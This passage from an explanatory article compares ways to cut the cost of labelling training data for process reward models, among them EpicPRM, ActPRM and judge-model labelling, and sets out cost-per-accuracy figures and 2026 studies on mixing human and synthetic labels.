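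Accuracy increased much less than the amount of data did. Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of 500 MATH problems by a vote among 64 answers, weighted by scores from a PRM trained on the OmegaPRM data. It solved 67.2% when the PRM was trained on the team's own step-by-step rollout data and 67.6% when it was trained on PRM800K. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 58.2%, 55.2% and 57.2%.

Using fewer rollouts does not always reduce running time, either. Ding and colleagues found tree search inefficient for large datasets because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, so it is hard to run many at once. They went back to plain rollouts.

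Sun, Du and colleagues changed the halving search in two ways for their method, EpicPRM. They noticed that errors tend to come early in solutions to hard problems and late in solutions to easy ones, so they move the first check accordingly. They also start with 16 rollouts and add more until at least ten succeed, up to 72.

Labelling the 800 wrong solutions this way took 27.3 million tokens, compared with 76.7 million for a step-by-step search with 48 rollouts per check. The paper reports this as a 64% saving. Halving alone saved 45%. The better starting point avoided only 81 of the remaining 2,620 checks, so nearly all of the extra saving came from using fewer rollouts.

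The saving looks large partly because 48 rollouts per check is six times the usual eight. EpicPRM still used about 34,000 tokens per solution, more than the estimated 22,100 for ordinary labelling with eight rollouts, but the two figures come from different models and solutions.

The resulting 50,000 labels were enough to train a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM that chose among 128 answers about as well as one trained on PRM800K. It did better for two of three answer models (38.0% against 35.8%, and 57.2% against 56.2%) and slightly worse for the third (61.8% against 62.2%). It was worse than the PRM800K model at locating errors, with an average ProcessBench F1 of 35.5 against 41.1, but better than one trained on *Math-Shepherd*, which scored 26.6.

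### Labelling only what the PRM is unsure about

A developer can also save money by not labeling solutions that would improve the PRM little. ActPRM, the method in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, gives one PRM several output layers, each of which scores every step independently. It checks the steps up to the first predicted error, and sends the solution to the judge if the layers' average score for any of those steps is from 0.05 to 0.95, or if their scores differ by more than a small amount.

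In Maya's pen problem, average scores of 0.99 for step 1 and 0.02 for step 2 would mean the PRM was already confident that step 2 was wrong. If its output layers also gave similar scores, the solution would need no label. If step 2 averaged 0.40 instead, the solution would go to the judge.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, labelling only those the PRM was unsure about gave an F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, the same F1 as training on all of them. Training on a random half gave an F1 3.3 points lower. QwQ-32B then labelled the 563,000 solutions that the PRM was unsure about in a new pool of about 1.06 million, which took 47% fewer labels than the full pool would have. Training on these raised the F1 to 75.0.

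ActPRM can't correct the PRM's confident mistakes. If the PRM rates an invalid argument as sound with high confidence, ActPRM won't send solutions containing that argument to the judge unless the PRM is uncertain about another step.

According to the paper, labelling for ActPRM took an estimated 1.2 billion tokens, about 6% of the 20.7 billion for the Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 73.5. The Qwen figure is based on 860,000 labelled solutions, but the released PRM's data came from a pool of 3 million, so ActPRM's true share may be even lower. The comparison also counts every token equally, whatever the size of the model that generated it, which favours ActPRM.

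### Cost per point of accuracy

Developers care about how much accuracy a budget buys. The PRMs in the next table all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their costs are based on the same assumed prices as before, with tokens from a 7-billion-parameter completer priced in proportion to its size. These costs exclude PRM training.

| Training labels | Estimated labelling cost | ProcessBench F1 |
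|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions (Qwen team) | $2,100 | 40.1 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | $150,000 | 56.5 |
| Cleaned rollouts, 101,000 solutions (Ding and colleagues) | $350 | 56.8 |
| Cleaned rollouts, 197,000 solutions (Ding and colleagues) | $750 | 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B as judge, 100,000 solutions | $100 | 67.3 |
| QwQ-32B as judge, 624,000 selected solutions (ActPRM) | $600 | 75.0 |

Even if these prices are wrong by a factor of ten, a strong judge gives the most accuracy for the money on this test. The judge-labelled data was also more varied, with 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems, while PRM800K covers only 12,000 problems. The ActPRM team thinks this variety matters more than the number of labels. PRMs trained on cleaned rollouts also raise many false alarms on olympiad problems, which the average F1 does not show.

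Each further point takes more labels or compute. ActPRM reached 68.0 with about 62,500 labels and needed roughly ten times as many to reach 75.0. Ding and colleagues used 200 GPU-hours on the second set of solutions, which added 2.3 points, at about 87 GPU-hours per point.

Random labelling mistakes do not cancel out a large price advantage. A standard result in learning theory is that if a share $\alpha$ of labels is wrong at random, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to

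$$\frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)^2}$$

This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 6.25 when 30% are wrong. At the 30% error rate, a rollout-labelled solution that costs 0.35 cents would effectively cost about 2.2 cents, still far less than having a person read it.

More labels don't help if the labels are wrong in consistent ways. Tang and colleagues' simple inserted bugs made their critic worse, so labels like those wouldn't be worth buying at any price. Improving labels can also help more than adding new ones. With 100,000 solutions, Ding and colleagues got an F1 of 52.5 using ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 using labels cleaned by combining rollouts with verdicts from QwQ-32B.

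A method that needs fewer labels may take longer to run. *VRPRM* (2025), a PRM for problems with images, used 5,500 step labels and 40,000 examples for reinforcement learning. It scored 7 points higher than a PRM trained on 400,000 examples, although the two had different base models. But it writes an analysis before scoring, which takes 2.1 seconds per example instead of 0.55.

The gap can be much wider. On four A100 GPUs, the PRM from Ding and colleagues scored 44 solutions a second, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used as a critic scored one every two seconds. At those rates, scoring ten million solutions would take about 250 GPU-hours with the PRM and 22,000 with the critic. Both exceed the 174 GPU-hours that the first set of labels took to produce, so for a heavily used evaluator, labeling may be a small part of the total compute.

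### Spending a budget on people and models together

Two studies from 2026 examine how to combine human and model-made data. Both use preference labels, which mark the better of two whole answers, so their results may not apply to step labels.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and synthetic pairs at equal cost. They estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. For synthetic pairs, a small model wrote the prompts and both answers, and Qwen3-32B chose the better answer by a vote over 32 judgments. These pairs cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

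The team trained three open models on synthetic data and on human data, and measured how often a judge model preferred their answers to reference answers. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget from 100 to 1,000 dollars, though most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, human data didn't match synthetic data until 13,000 dollars, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, it never matched synthetic data. Small amounts of human data even made results worse, with one model's win rate falling from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled summary pairs.

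Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data usually produced worse models than using the better source alone. For one Llama model, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons on summaries, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. A model also judged these comparisons, which could favour synthetic training data, but it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

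Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did get a benefit from mixing, by giving each training example its own weight. They trained reward models on preferences from people and from Gemini 3 Flash, minimising

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z_i$, and $w_i$ is that example's weight. The method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's performance on a trusted set of examples, then adjusts the weights to improve it. Helpful Gemini labels gain weight and harmful ones lose it.

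With these weights, the mixture beat both human data alone and the same mixture with equal weights. This may explain why Banerjee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing, although they trained models to write answers rather than judge them. Driss and colleagues did not compare the sources at equal cost, and their method needs trusted examples to guide it (3,000 in one experiment and 6,796 in another). A PRM developer could try the same approach, using a few thousand human step labels to weight each rollout or judge label.
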